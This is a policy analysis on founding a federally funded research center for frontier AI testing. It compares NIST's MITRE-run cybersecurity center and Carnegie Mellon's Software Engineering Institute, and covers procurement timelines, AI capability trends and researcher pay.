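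## What does NIST's cybersecurity research center show?

The Commerce Department has founded one FFRDC before, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs for NIST. The center supports a government laboratory without replacing it and works with companies that volunteer their products. An AI testing center could use the same arrangement, but AI companies would risk much more by taking part.

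### Why NIST wanted it

In February 2012 NIST, the state of Maryland and Montgomery County set up the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Engineers from government, universities and companies work there on ways to secure businesses using products already on the market. In April 2013 NIST announced that it wanted a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to support the NCCoE. It expected an FFRDC to assemble people and equipment quickly, and to work with rival vendors without favoring any.

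NIST's *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014) contains the agency's replies to public comments. Most of the 46 commenters asked about the contract, and only three comments opposed the center itself. Two commenters argued that hundreds of private firms could do the work. Two also thought ordinary contracting rules could deal with conflicts of interest, for instance by making a firm sell part of its business.

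NIST accepted that private firms might have the skills but doubted that they would be as objective. The center's operator might see the intellectual property of many competing companies, so NIST wanted an operator with no commercial use for what it learned. NIST gave no evidence that for-profit contractors had behaved worse in similar work. Still, the concern about rivals' secrets is reasonable, and it would apply even more to an organization that sees unreleased models from several AI companies.

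NIST also had to explain why none of the 40 existing FFRDCs could meet its needs. Only the Software Engineering Institute had cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement, and NIST judged its focus too narrow because the new center had to help businesses adopt products they could already buy. Commerce would probably need a more thorough review to justify an AI center, because many FFRDCs now work on AI, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in its proposal for such a center.

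### How NIST orders and pays for the work

Federal employees manage the NCCoE. MITRE provides research and engineering, manages projects and runs the building. It won the contract in September 2014. NIST capped the contract at $5 billion over 25 years, divided into five-year periods, and placed three initial orders worth about $29 million. In October 2024, MITRE announced the latest renewal, which extends the contract through 2029 (MITRE, 2024).

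The contract does not commit NIST to spending close to the ceiling. NIST buys work through task orders and negotiates the cost and terms of each one with MITRE before the work starts. MITRE competed for the main contract but does not have to compete for each order. One commenter warned that founding the center would expose NIST to "significant cost vulnerabilities", and NIST replied that negotiating each order would keep costs under control. Under recent orders, NIST pays MITRE its costs plus a fixed fee, so the government bears most of the risk that a job will take longer than planned.

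Some orders are for routine support, such as the $3.4 million order for managing the laboratory's facilities in 2024–25 described in Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE*. Other agencies can also use the contract. In September 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered up to $8.2 million of support for the public catalog of known software flaws, according to HigherGov (2025), a website that tracks federal contracts. HigherGov also lists a $1.9 million order to help the Space Force with cybersecurity. An AI center at Commerce could presumably take orders from the Energy Department or the NSA in the same way.

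By March 2025 the government had committed about $230 million under the contract, according to HigherGov. That is about 5% of the ceiling and averages roughly $22 million a year, compared with the $200 million the ceiling would have allowed. The Federation of American Scientists calls the center the fourth smallest FFRDC. NIST can order only what its own budget or another agency's will cover, so a high contract ceiling would not guarantee a large AI center.

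The contract record gives no headcount. HigherGov estimates that two of the larger orders from 2025 each pay for 52 full-time staff, and that the Space Force order pays for 10. All three estimates come to about $190,000 a person, so HigherGov probably calculates them from the value of each order. At that rate, $22 million a year would pay for roughly 115 people.

It is hard to tell whether the government gets good value from the center, because neither NIST's reviews of it nor any outside audit appears to be public.

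The Commerce Department's inspector general examined another NIST program in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Contract analysts add severity scores and product details to the database's reports of software flaws. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* reports that NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor, yet had no replacement ready when the old contract lapsed in February 2024. The database is not part of the FFRDC, but an AI center would also depend on NIST to place orders on time, and its staff could not keep testing new models during a similar gap between contracts.

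### From a problem to a practice guide

Companies join the laboratory's projects by signing cooperative research and development agreements with NIST. Under such an agreement, federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and space, but not money, so the companies cover their own costs. The first 11 companies signed up in April 2013 and pledged hardware, software, staff and advice on good practice, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2013).

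One project on "zero trust" went through every stage. A zero-trust network checks each request for access, even from someone already inside. In October 2020 the laboratory published a description of the problem it wanted to solve, and NIST used a notice in the Federal Register to invite vendors to take part. Twenty-four companies joined. Engineers from NIST, MITRE and the vendors combined the companies' products into working systems and ran them through the same access scenarios.

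NIST released drafts for public comment starting in 2022 and published the final guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, in June 2025. The guide describes 19 example systems in enough detail for an organization to build something similar. It does not rank the products used in them, and NIST cautions that naming a product is not an endorsement.

The laboratory has started to apply this method to AI. Early in 2026 NIST published a concept paper on how AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, should prove their identity and get permission to act. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that comments were open until April 2. A concept paper comes early in the process, before vendors bring in their products. This one concerns how an organization can use agents securely, whereas a frontier evaluation might test whether the underlying model could help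 someone attack a power grid.

### What an AI center could copy

The division of work between NIST and MITRE would be the easiest part of the cybersecurity center to copy. CAISI's staff could choose which models to test, negotiate access with developers and decide what to publish, while a contractor's staff built and ran the tests. In 2013 NIST noted that FFRDCs can divide control between government and contractor in various ways, and it chose to keep overall management of the laboratory itself. Doing the same for AI would address some concerns about contractors making government decisions, though CAISI would need more staff to manage the contractor.

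The cybersecurity center's success in attracting companies is weaker evidence that an AI center would attract developers. A vendor that joins a project gets good advertising, because it can show its product working in a government laboratory and NIST then describes the result in a public guide. An AI developer that submits a model might learn that its safeguards fail, and the government might then restrict exports or press the developer to delay the release. The developer would also have to lend the center a model, which is far more sensitive than a commercial security product, and MITRE disclosed a breach of one of its research networks in 2024.

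An AI center would also find it harder to work around a company's refusal. When a maker of security software declines to join a project, the laboratory can usually find a competitor with a similar product. But if OpenAI declines to submit its newest model, the government can't learn what that model can do by testing Google's.

CAISI's own experience is more relevant and more encouraging. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements CAISI signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part. So developers will cooperate with testers who are looking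 for problems, at least while cooperation is voluntary and the testers work for the government. They might be warier of a contractor's employees, who could later take jobs with a rival, although government employees can do that too.

The zero-trust project's process would also be far too slow for testing new AI releases. It took more than four and a half years to get from the problem description to the final guide, with much of that time spent building many systems and revising drafts. That makes sense for guidance that organizations may use for years, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. An AI center could use a similar process to develop test methods with industry, though it would need a much quicker one for the tests themselves.

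### NIST's AI work with MITRE

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced a $20 million investment in two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both, building on its work at the cybersecurity center and using tools such as ATLAS, its public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems.

NIST had already ordered both centers under the existing cybersecurity contract, so despite their name they are not new FFRDCs. According to HigherGov (2025), the manufacturing order was worth $9.895 million for the year from September 30, 2025, and the infrastructure order was worth $9.885 million for the year from October 30. Together, the two orders were worth nearly as much as the whole FFRDC had received in an average year.

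Neither center's main job is testing frontier AI models. In August 2026 NIST reported that the manufacturing center had launched a project on drones for civilian and military use, and hoped to use AI to increase production capabilities tenfold in two years. The infrastructure center was to develop AI agents that detect cyberthreats and fix the damage very quickly in places such as power grids, water plants and hospitals. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio had told CyberScoop that water and power should be among the center's first priorities.

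NIST said in its original announcement that the centers would develop "technology evaluations", and mentioned threats from adversaries' use of AI and the risks of relying on insecure AI. But in the same announcement, it described CAISI as leading the evaluation of American and foreign systems. MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026) presents the two centers mainly as a way to move applied AI research into use. It also quotes MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, calling independent testing and evaluation one of the company's key capabilities, so MITRE would probably welcome more of that work.

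The two orders cost about twice CAISI's yearly appropriation of $10 million, and NIST said it would rely on existing resources. NIST may not have been free to spend the same money on CAISI. But it found the money for AI work that suited the administration's priorities, so a lack of funds at NIST is less likely to be the only reason CAISI is small.

The orders also weaken the case for a new FFRDC. Commerce would find it harder to show that existing sources fall short, because it already has an FFRDC contract with more than $4 billion of unused capacity. It also placed its first big AI order there within about three months of the White House's AI Action Plan. HigherGov lists the manufacturing order as "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services". If a project to speed up drone production fits within a cybersecurity center's mission, testing whether a model can break into computer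 networks should fit easily.

Testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would fit the cybersecurity center less well, as would advising on export controls. NIST might have to change the center's basic mission to include this work, which would take as much justification as creating a new center. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that Commerce would need to define the boundary between the Federation's proposed laboratory and the cybersecurity center, but it does not say where the boundary should be.

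The practical argument for a separate center is stronger than the legal one. MITRE has not built a record in frontier testing through its two AI centers, and one-year orders make it hard to recruit scarce researchers. NIST calls both projects two-year sprints, so even they need follow-on funding after the first year. Founding a new center would also let NIST consider operators with more experience with frontier models.

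NIST could still test the arrangement first by ordering a year of cyber evaluations from MITRE under the existing contract, having CAISI supervise them, and seeing whether developers agree to give MITRE's staff access. This would be much the same trial as TACK, the Federation's proposed prototype, without founding another FFRDC.

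## What does the Software Engineering Institute show?

The Defense Department founded the Software Engineering Institute in 1984, when people still debated whether writing software was engineering. Carnegie Mellon University runs the institute in Pittsburgh. Companies in dozens of countries adopted methods it developed, and it organized much of the early response to attacks on the internet. The comparison is useful because an AI testing center would also start in a young field with few settled methods. But the evidence that the institute's methods improved software is much weaker than the evidence that they spread.

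### A shortage of software experts

By the early 1980s the department depended on software for its most important systems, and officials knew that software often made those systems late or caused them to fail. Druffel (2017) describes several causes in *A Technical History of the SEI*. Programmers wrote much of the code in low-level languages, some of which only one military service used, so they couldn't use newer tools. Managers settled the hardware design first and assumed that programmers could work around it later.

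The department also had too few specialists when it was developing a new programming language, Ada, and so did the existing FFRDCs. Companies and universities were willing to lend people, but the department had no quick way to bring them in. Supporters of a new AI center now make much the same argument about Commerce.

The idea for the institute came out of a wider Pentagon software program in 1982. There had been no new FFRDC for 20 years, and resistance to creating one threatened to delay the whole program. The Pentagon went ahead with the program and asked a panel of industry and university leaders to consider the institute separately. The panel strongly supported it. In May 1984 the Pentagon invited universities to bid, and seven teams did, amid heavy lobbying. Carnegie Mellon won the five-year, $100 million contract in December.

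Under the original plan, 60% of the institute's core funding would go to getting good methods into use, 20% to direct help for military projects, and 10% each to research and education. Research got a small share because the planners thought that useful techniques already existed but that working engineers weren't using them.

The institute's staff first worked in an old factory while the university put up a building. Robert Kent, the Air Force's first program manager for the institute, recalls in a foreword to the history that it lost two directors in its first year of operation because of conflicting pressures from the Pentagon, universities and industry. Larry Druffel, who had helped conceive the institute while at the Pentagon, took over in 1986 and stayed for ten years. He also wrote the history, which is detailed but not neutral.

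The institute's staff has grown from 15 to more than 600, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* reports that in 2025 the department awarded the university another five-year contract, worth $1.5 billion, without competition. As with NIST's cybersecurity center, the contract's value is a poor guide to spending. The Federation of American Scientists puts the institute's budget at about $130 million a year, or $650 million over five years.

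### The Capability Maturity Model

In 1986 the institute hired Watts Humphrey, who was retiring from IBM after leading its work on managing software development. IBM had noticed that some of its sites performed more predictably than others and compared them to find out why. That year the Air Force and MITRE asked the institute for a way to judge whether a contractor was likely to do good software work. In 1987 the institute published a questionnaire, a five-level scale and brief instructions for assessors. After several years of workshops and outside reviews, it published the full Capability Maturity Model in 1991 and a revision in 1993.

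| Level | Name | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Works without stable processes, so success depends on individuals |
| 2 | Repeatable | Tracks cost, schedule and requirements well enough to repeat earlier successes |
| 3 | Defined | Documents a standard process and adapts it to each project |
| 4 | Managed | Measures its processes and products, and uses the numbers to control them |
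| 5 | Optimizing | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and keep improving |

To reach a level, an organization had to meet the goals for every practice area at that level and below. Level 2, for instance, included project planning and tracking versions of the code.

At first, companies used the model to improve their own work. A trained team gave them the questionnaire, visited the site, and reported on what to fix first. Institute staff did all these assessments themselves before training outside firms to do them.

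Then the Air Force asked for a way to assess its contractors, which created what Druffel calls a "serious dilemma". The institute had told companies from the beginning that it would protect their confidential information. If it told the people awarding contracts about companies' weaknesses, the companies would have little reason to be frank. The institute therefore designed a separate evaluation for government purchasing offices and supplied the training and instructions. The two methods sometimes gave inconsistent results, so in 1995 the institute published a common standard for them.

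An AI center would face the same dilemma from the start. Developers who now give CAISI access to models with weakened safeguards might hesitate to give the center that access if the same staff also produced the findings that officials use to restrict a model. The center could separate the two jobs, as the institute did, but it would need enough experts for both, and the two teams might reach different conclusions about the same model.

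### Did better ratings mean better software?

The model and its 2002 successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, became popular far beyond the defense industry. Druffel reports that more than 150,000 people took the introductory course and that organizations in 74 countries reported appraisals. In 2012 the institute transferred the work to a subsidiary of the university's commercial arm.

The evidence of benefits is weaker. Druffel reports productivity gains of 25% or more and cuts of up to 80% in testing costs and schedules. These figures come from the institute's own study of the Team Software Process, a companion method for individual teams, and not from the maturity model, though in one passage he credits the gains to the institute's management methods in general. He is more careful about the assessments, writing that organizations became more consistent and "presumably" improved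 the quality of their software.

GAO's *DOD Information Technology* (2001) compared the department's efforts to improve its software processes with IDEAL, another of the institute's methods. Some units had strong programs, which were credited with producing better software faster and at lower cost. Others had no such programs, 16 years after the institute opened. In a related review that year, GAO found that important defense technology programs still cost more, took longer and delivered less than promised, according to Government Executive's *GAO tells Pentagon to share software best practices* (2001). The institute is not solely to blame, since it had no power to make military offices adopt its methods.

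Companies also had reasons to want the rating itself. Defense Industry Daily's *Carnegie Mellon Contracted for Software R&D* describes the model as a certification goal for many defense firms, and in 2009 a Lockheed Martin executive said that her unit's level 5 rating put it ahead of many competitors. A firm in that position may write documents to satisfy an assessor whether or not its engineers follow them. The Air Force seems to have worried about this, because it worked with the institute on quick reviews to check that contractors were working at the level described in their proposals.

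Even a deserved rating is weak evidence of a particular product's quality, because a disciplined company can still build the wrong thing. People who worked on the later model for purchasing offices recognized that a highly rated supplier may still deliver a poor system if the government keeps changing its requirements.

Defenders can reasonably answer that the government has to choose a contractor before there is any product to inspect, when a company's habits are some of the best evidence available. Druffel also cites a 1997 study in which organizations considered their assessments accurate and useful for planning improvements. This is some evidence in the model's favor, although these organizations had already invested in the process. Capers Jones, a software productivity researcher, said the model was "not a panacea" and might create some problems, but that it had generally benefited the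 large organizations that used it.

AI testers can often examine the product itself before its release, so they don't have to rely as much on the developer's habits. That favors testing models directly over rating companies' procedures. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would judge safety frameworks, which is much closer to a maturity assessment. They could easily encounter the same problem, a developer with excellent documents and a dangerous model.

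### The CERT Coordination Center

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. The program, known as the Morris worm, disabled about a tenth of the network's roughly 88,000 computers. The experts who could stop it normally communicated over the network, and many sites had disconnected themselves, so those who had a remedy struggled to share it.

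The following week, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked the institute to create a permanent point of contact for such emergencies. The CERT Coordination Center opened on December 6 with one institute employee, an administrative assistant, and three part-time staff borrowed from the computing department. It took its first call within hours of DARPA's public announcement and issued its first security advisory before the end of the year.

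The founders wanted a neutral body outside government with no regulatory authority. Its handling of software flaws shows how that works in practice:

1. Someone reports a flaw. The center can keep that person's identity from the company that made the software.
2. The center contacts the company. If several rivals' products have the same flaw, it works with all of them.
3. The company normally has 45 days to fix the problem before the center makes it public. It can ask for longer if the repair is complicated.
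4. If attackers are already using the flaw, the center discloses it without waiting.

The deadline gives companies a reason to act even though the center can't fine them or order a recall. By 2012 the center had working relationships with more than 600 technology vendors. It also helped set up the US government's national response team and an international association of such teams, which had 289 members by January 2013.

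Druffel says vendors now release safer products partly because of the center, but his evidence is mostly testimonials. He also says the center's experts saw the same programming mistakes for more than 15 years before they began developing tools to help vendors find flaws before release. Publicity was evidently better at getting companies to repair individual flaws than at getting them to change how they wrote software.

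In some ways, the center is a better precedent for AI than the ratings. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too, and a neutral body could warn all of them at once. But a software company can usually patch a flaw, while an AI developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability without damaging useful ones. It also can't recall copies of a model whose weights it has already published. A 45-day deadline would be hard to apply in these cases, and publishing the details might help attackers more than defenders.

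### AI security and contractor certification

In late 2023 the institute formed an AI Security Incident Response Team, which applies the CERT center's approach to flaws and attacks involving AI systems. Most of the institute's other AI work concerns "AI engineering", or how to build AI systems that the military can rely on. The incident team gives the institute useful experience with AI security, but frontier evaluations may also look for dangerous abilities in a model that is working as its developer intended, and an incident team would not normally do that.

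The institute also worked with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to help the Defense Department design the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks that contractors protect sensitive government information. The first version, released in 2020, had five levels, like the older maturity model. The department reduced them to three in 2021, after complaints about cost and complexity, and began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025.

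Contractors at the lowest level assess themselves, while many at the middle level need an outside assessor. The department decides which contracts require which level. An AI center could write standards in the same way and leave an agency to enforce them. That process can take years, as nearly six passed between the program's first version and its use in contracts.

### What an AI center would need

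The maturity model spread partly because the Defense Department bought a lot of software and used the evaluations to choose suppliers. A contractor that ignored them could lose business. Most frontier AI developers depend much less on federal contracts, so an AI center would have less leverage unless Congress or a large purchasing agency attached consequences to its findings.

Having a customer also changed the institute's work. Part of its budget paid for direct support to military offices, which began to treat that support as free, so the Air Force encouraged the institute to charge them. Demand grew until direct support dominated the institute's work, and in 2010 the department told it to spend its core funding mainly on research. An AI center would probably face the same pressure, because agencies would want urgent tests of each new model. It would need separate funding for research on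 test methods.

The freedom to publish was also important. The institute released its questionnaires and guides, and its experts have written more than 100 books, so companies could learn its methods and other firms could teach them. An AI center would have to be more selective, because developers could train models to answer any test questions it published, and some questions would reveal dangerous information. It could still publish its general methods and many of its results. A center under a publication ban like the one the administration imposed on CAISI would find it much harder to persuade others to adopt its methods.

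Carnegie Mellon supplied the institute's first researchers and helped it create a master's degree in software engineering. By August 2014 the institute had also hosted 306 visiting scientists and 292 people on loan from industry and government, who could stay for up to 18 months. An AI center would benefit from similar exchanges, though it would have to prevent staff on loan from one developer from accessing another's models.

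An AI center would find it harder to reproduce the institute's supply of methods. When the institute began work on the maturity model, IBM and other companies already knew a good deal about running software projects, and the institute's main contribution was to collect and organize that knowledge. An AI center would have to invent much of what it was supposed to spread, so the institute's original allocation of only 10% to research would be a poor guide.

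The other large difference is the pace of change. The National Academies' *Ada and Beyond* (1997) says that software engineering technology and practice had changed fundamentally over the previous decade. Even so, the institute could take about seven years to go from its first work on the maturity model to the 1993 revision and still publish something useful. Frontier models change much faster, and a test that was difficult for one may be too easy for the next.

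But the institute worked much faster when it had to. It published the first assessment method about a year after starting, and improved it as companies used it. The CERT center opened five weeks after the Morris worm. The institute could open it that quickly because it already had a contract, a sponsor and a building. This adds to the case for starting urgent AI tests at an existing FFRDC.

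## How long would a new center take to open?

Commerce would probably need two to three years to get useful tests out of a new FFRDC. NIST took 17 months to get from the first public notice to a contract for the cybersecurity center, not counting the planning beforehand or the hiring afterwards. The British and American AI institutes did not have to choose an operator, and each published its first model tests about a year after its government announced the effort.

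### Justification and public notice

A sponsor starting now would normally follow the rewritten FAR. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, issued its interim text on research contracting on July 24, 2025, according to Schwabe's *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction* (2025). "Virtually all" agencies have adopted the interim texts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), but the council has given no date for a final rule. Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), notes that some of the formal proposals go further than the interim texts. The steps could therefore change partway through for a sponsor that began in early 2027.

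In every version so far, the sponsor must first establish that existing sources cannot effectively meet its research need. It must also define the center's mission clearly enough to distinguish its work from that of other contractors, set up cost controls, and make sure the government has enough experts to judge the results. The FAR sets no deadline for any of this. Commerce would have to rule out every existing FFRDC, as NIST did in 2013, and those now include Commerce's own cybersecurity center. It would also have to consider private AI evaluators.

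The next step is public notice. The older codified text, *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, refers to another part of the FAR for the details. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes the requirement as at least three notices over 90 days, in both the government's contracting portal and the Federal Register. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that the rewrite requires only one notice, in the portal, at least 90 days before the contract action. The notice must still ask for comments. The change saves some paperwork but very little time, because the wait is still 90 days.

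It is less clear whether the White House has to review the plan. The Federation says the Office of Federal Procurement Policy must review it, but neither version of the FAR's list of founding steps includes that review. Both versions require the sponsor to notify a different White House office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The procurement office may still have a say under some other policy, and founding a center over its objections would be foolish.

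The head of the sponsoring agency must approve the center. At Commerce, an official designated in the department's acquisition manual can give this approval, according to *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2010), CustomsMobile's copy of the department's contracting rules.

A further delay can apply to Defense Department money. The secretaries of defense and homeland security, the heads of the military services and NASA's administrator may not spend it on operating a newer FFRDC until 60 days after they send Congress a report. The rule doesn't cover Commerce, but it could matter if the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, wanted to help pay for running Commerce's center.

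### Money and an operator

The FAR requires reasonably steady support for an FFRDC, so Commerce would need more than one year's funding. If the president requested the money in the budget due in early 2027, the center would normally get nothing before the fiscal year starting that October. NIST could perhaps begin sooner with existing funds, as it did when it ordered $20 million of AI work from MITRE. That amount would be enough for something close to the Federation's small prototype, TACK. But a university or nonprofit might not want to build a laboratory, or be able to recruit for one, without some assurance of funding in later years.

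Commerce would next choose an operator. For a noncommercial contract of this size, an agency must normally post a notice at least 15 days before it asks for proposals. The rule proposed in the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) would require this notice even when an agency cites national security to limit competition, unless the notice itself would reveal something sensitive.

Bidders then write proposals, and officials evaluate them and negotiate. The Software Engineering Institute's competition in 1984 took about seven months from invitation to contract. The notice period took only about three of NIST's 17 months. Answering comments, running the competition and negotiating with MITRE presumably took most of the rest.

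Commerce might be able to skip the competition under the legal exception for FFRDCs. That could save several months, but Commerce would be choosing an operator for a new kind of work without seeing what others would offer. Skipping the competition would also annoy the organizations that had hoped to bid.

The new rules might add a step. The proposed rule on contract types would make fixed-price contracts the preferred form. An agency that wanted another type would have to justify it in writing and, above certain amounts, get approval from the agency head, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). NIST has used cost-plus-fixed-fee orders at its cybersecurity center, and frontier testing is hard to price in advance. If the final rule covers FFRDCs without an exception, Commerce would also have to justify using a contract that isn't fixed-price. This would be a minor burden,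 and officials could prepare the justification while they waited for proposals.

A losing bidder can protest the award to GAO, which has 100 days by law to decide. A protest filed promptly usually stops work on the contract in the meantime, so one protest could add more than three months, and an agency that loses may have to repeat part of the competition. Companies can also protest to the agency itself. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports that the proposed rules would set a 35-day target for those cases. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* describes the change as moving protests from GAO to the agencies. Schwabe's narrower account is probably right, because GAO's power to hear protests comes from a statute, which the FAR Council can't repeal.

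### From contract to first result

The Federation estimates that a new center takes "roughly 12–18 months from notice of intent to full operation", but the dates for its two examples run only until an operator was chosen. The cybersecurity center took 17 months to reach that point, from April 22, 2013 to September 24, 2014, when MITRE won the contract. For the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, the Department of Homeland Security gave notice on April 3, 2008 and chose MITRE as the operator in 2009, between nine and 21 months later.

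The operator has to build a staff after it wins the contract. The Software Engineering Institute published its first method for assessing contractors more than two years after the contract award, though it spent only about a year on that method. An AI center could move faster because CAISI could share its existing methods and relationships with developers. But the center would still have to hire researchers, get computers, protect the models it received and, for some tests, obtain security clearances.

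Six to 12 months from contract to first useful test seems a reasonable guess for an operator that already has buildings and some suitable staff. Adding three to six months of preparation before the notice and 17 months from notice to award brings the total to 26 to 35 months. If the decision came in January 2027, the first tests would take place between March and December 2029. A protest or a late appropriation would delay them, while a determined sponsor that already had funding might get them started several months sooner.

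Institutes inside government have started faster. The UK government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. That month the prime minister said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and in May 2024 the institute published test results for five unnamed models.

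In the US, the Commerce Department announced its institute on November 1, 2023 and named Elizabeth Kelly as director the following February. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its first model test, published jointly with the British institute that November, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Body | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
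| Software Engineering Institute | Invitation to bid, May 1984 | Contract, December 1984 | 7 months |
| Homeland Security Institute | Authorizing law, November 2002 | Creation, April 2004 | 17 months |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Notice, April 2008 | Choice of operator, 2009 | 9 to 21 months |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | First notice, April 2013 | Contract, September 2014 | 17 months |
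| UK institute, counting the taskforce | Announcement, April 2023 | First published model tests, May 2024 | 13 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announcement, November 2023 | First published model test, November 2024 | 12 months |

The real gap is wider than the table shows, because the institutes' times run until a published test, while most of the FFRDCs' times run only until a contract. The institutes could start with a handful of people and add others later, and they could borrow officials who already worked for the government. An FFRDC can't start until its sponsor has chosen an organization to run it.

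An institute can run its first test early and still lack adequate capacity. CAISI published its first result after a year but is still small three years after its founding. An FFRDC that took three years to open could overtake an institute that started sooner if it then grew quickly and Congress funded the growth.

### How much AI could change in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps about every four months since 2024.

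NIST needed 17 months to get from Commerce's published notice to a signed contract. If the newest models could handle one-hour tasks at the start of that period, the newest models at the end would handle tasks of about 19 hours with a doubling time of four months, or a little over five hours with a doubling time of seven months.

Most of the delays that matter to users are longer than 17 months. Over 26 months, the low end of the estimate above, the same rates would give about 90-fold and 13-fold growth.

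I̶t would be a mistake to put much weight on any of these numbers.

The tasks were mostly in software, a 50% success rate is low for many uses, and the faster rate is based on fewer models and a shorter period. Small changes in the doubling time also make a large difference. If it were five months, task length would grow about 11-fold over 17 months instead of 19-fold. Even a 19-fold increase in task length would not make a model 19 times as dangerous. The trend could slow if computing power becomes harder to add, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

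The illustration is still useful for writing the contract. If Commerce specified particular tests in its request for proposals, many of them would probably be too easy by the time the operator ran them. Commerce should instead choose an operator for its ability to keep inventing tests. A center with that ability would not be obsolete when it opened, however much the models had changed. The main harm from the delay would be that models were released in the meantime without adequate testing, and the extent of that harm depends on who else is testing them.

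### Ways to start sooner

The fastest way to use an FFRDC is to place orders with an existing one. If the work fits the center's mission, the sponsor doesn't have to publish a notice, choose a new operator or get approval to found a center. The work still takes time after an order starts. NIST's order for the manufacturing center took effect in September 2025, and NIST reported in August 2026 that the center had launched its drone project.

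Using another agency's center would take more paperwork. Commerce would need the sponsor's permission and would have to document why it was not using private industry. It would also have to prepare a formal justification where the law on purchases between agencies requires one. This should all take far less than 17 months.

If the work did not fit an existing center's mission, changing the mission would take the same justification and 90-day wait as founding a center. But the sponsor would already have an operator with staff and buildings, so it could avoid the longest part of the process. A rival might protest that the new work went beyond the contract the operator originally won.

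A small prototype would save less time than its supporters suggest. The Federation expects TACK to show results "on an accelerated timeline", and a smaller center would be easier to staff. But easier staffing would save time only after the award, so a trial at an existing center would still be much quicker.

Congress could speed this up by passing a law that *requires* the center, because the FAR waives the public notice only when a law requires the action. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 *authorized* the Department of Homeland Security to establish FFRDCs, and the department still published a notice before founding a new one in 2008. The department's first center opened about 17 months after the act, although the department was also new and had many other duties.

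Even a law that only required an AI center would save just the 90-day notice period. It would save far more time if it also provided several years of funding and either named the operator or set a deadline for choosing one. Naming the operator would be quickest, but it would invite lobbying from universities and their home-state senators, much as the Software Engineering Institute's competition did. Congress would also have to pass the law first, which could easily take longer than 90 days.

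CAISI can keep testing models while a new center is being set up, so a late opening would not leave the government without a tester. But Commerce would need the same few experts who do that testing to define the center's mission, judge the proposals and check the operator's early work. Unless CAISI got more staff first, founding the center could reduce government testing for two years or more.

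## Could a research center hire the people it needs?

An FFRDC could legally pay an AI researcher several times as much as CAISI usually can. To pay many researchers that much, it would need a much larger budget per employee than the Software Engineering Institute has. More money would also help CAISI, which can already exceed the normal federal pay limit for a few experts. The UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, although it advertises salaries no higher than CAISI's.

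### What the government can pay

In February 2026 CAISI advertised for technical staff at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The top figure is the usual ceiling on federal salaries. Pay tables from the White House (2025) set the highest base salary on the ordinary federal scale at $164,301 and add 33.94% in Washington or 46.34% in San Francisco to reflect local pay. Without the ceiling, someone at the top of that scale would earn about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco. NIST has its own pay bands, but the 2026 chart in its *Alternative Personnel Management System* also stops at $197,200.

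There are exceptions for senior people. *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, from the federal personnel office (OPM), allows up to $228,000 for senior scientific posts. Under *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024), in the U.S. Code, NIST can appoint up to 15 experts and pay them as much as the Vice President's salary, which is officially $292,300 in 2026. But OPM notes that Congress had frozen the Vice President's actual pay through at least January 30, so NIST's real limit may have been lower.

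CAISI has to share those 15 posts with the rest of NIST, and the authority expires on August 9, 2027. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI 15 posts of its own on the same terms, according to the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Another bill before Congress, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would double NIST's allowance to 30 and extend it to the end of 2035.

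### What a contractor can pay

The operator of an FFRDC sets its own salaries, but the government caps how much of each salary it will reimburse. *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year CY 2026*, by the consultancy Redstone GCI, calculates the 2026 cap at $695,000, up from $540,000 in 2019. An operator can pay more if it covers the difference itself.

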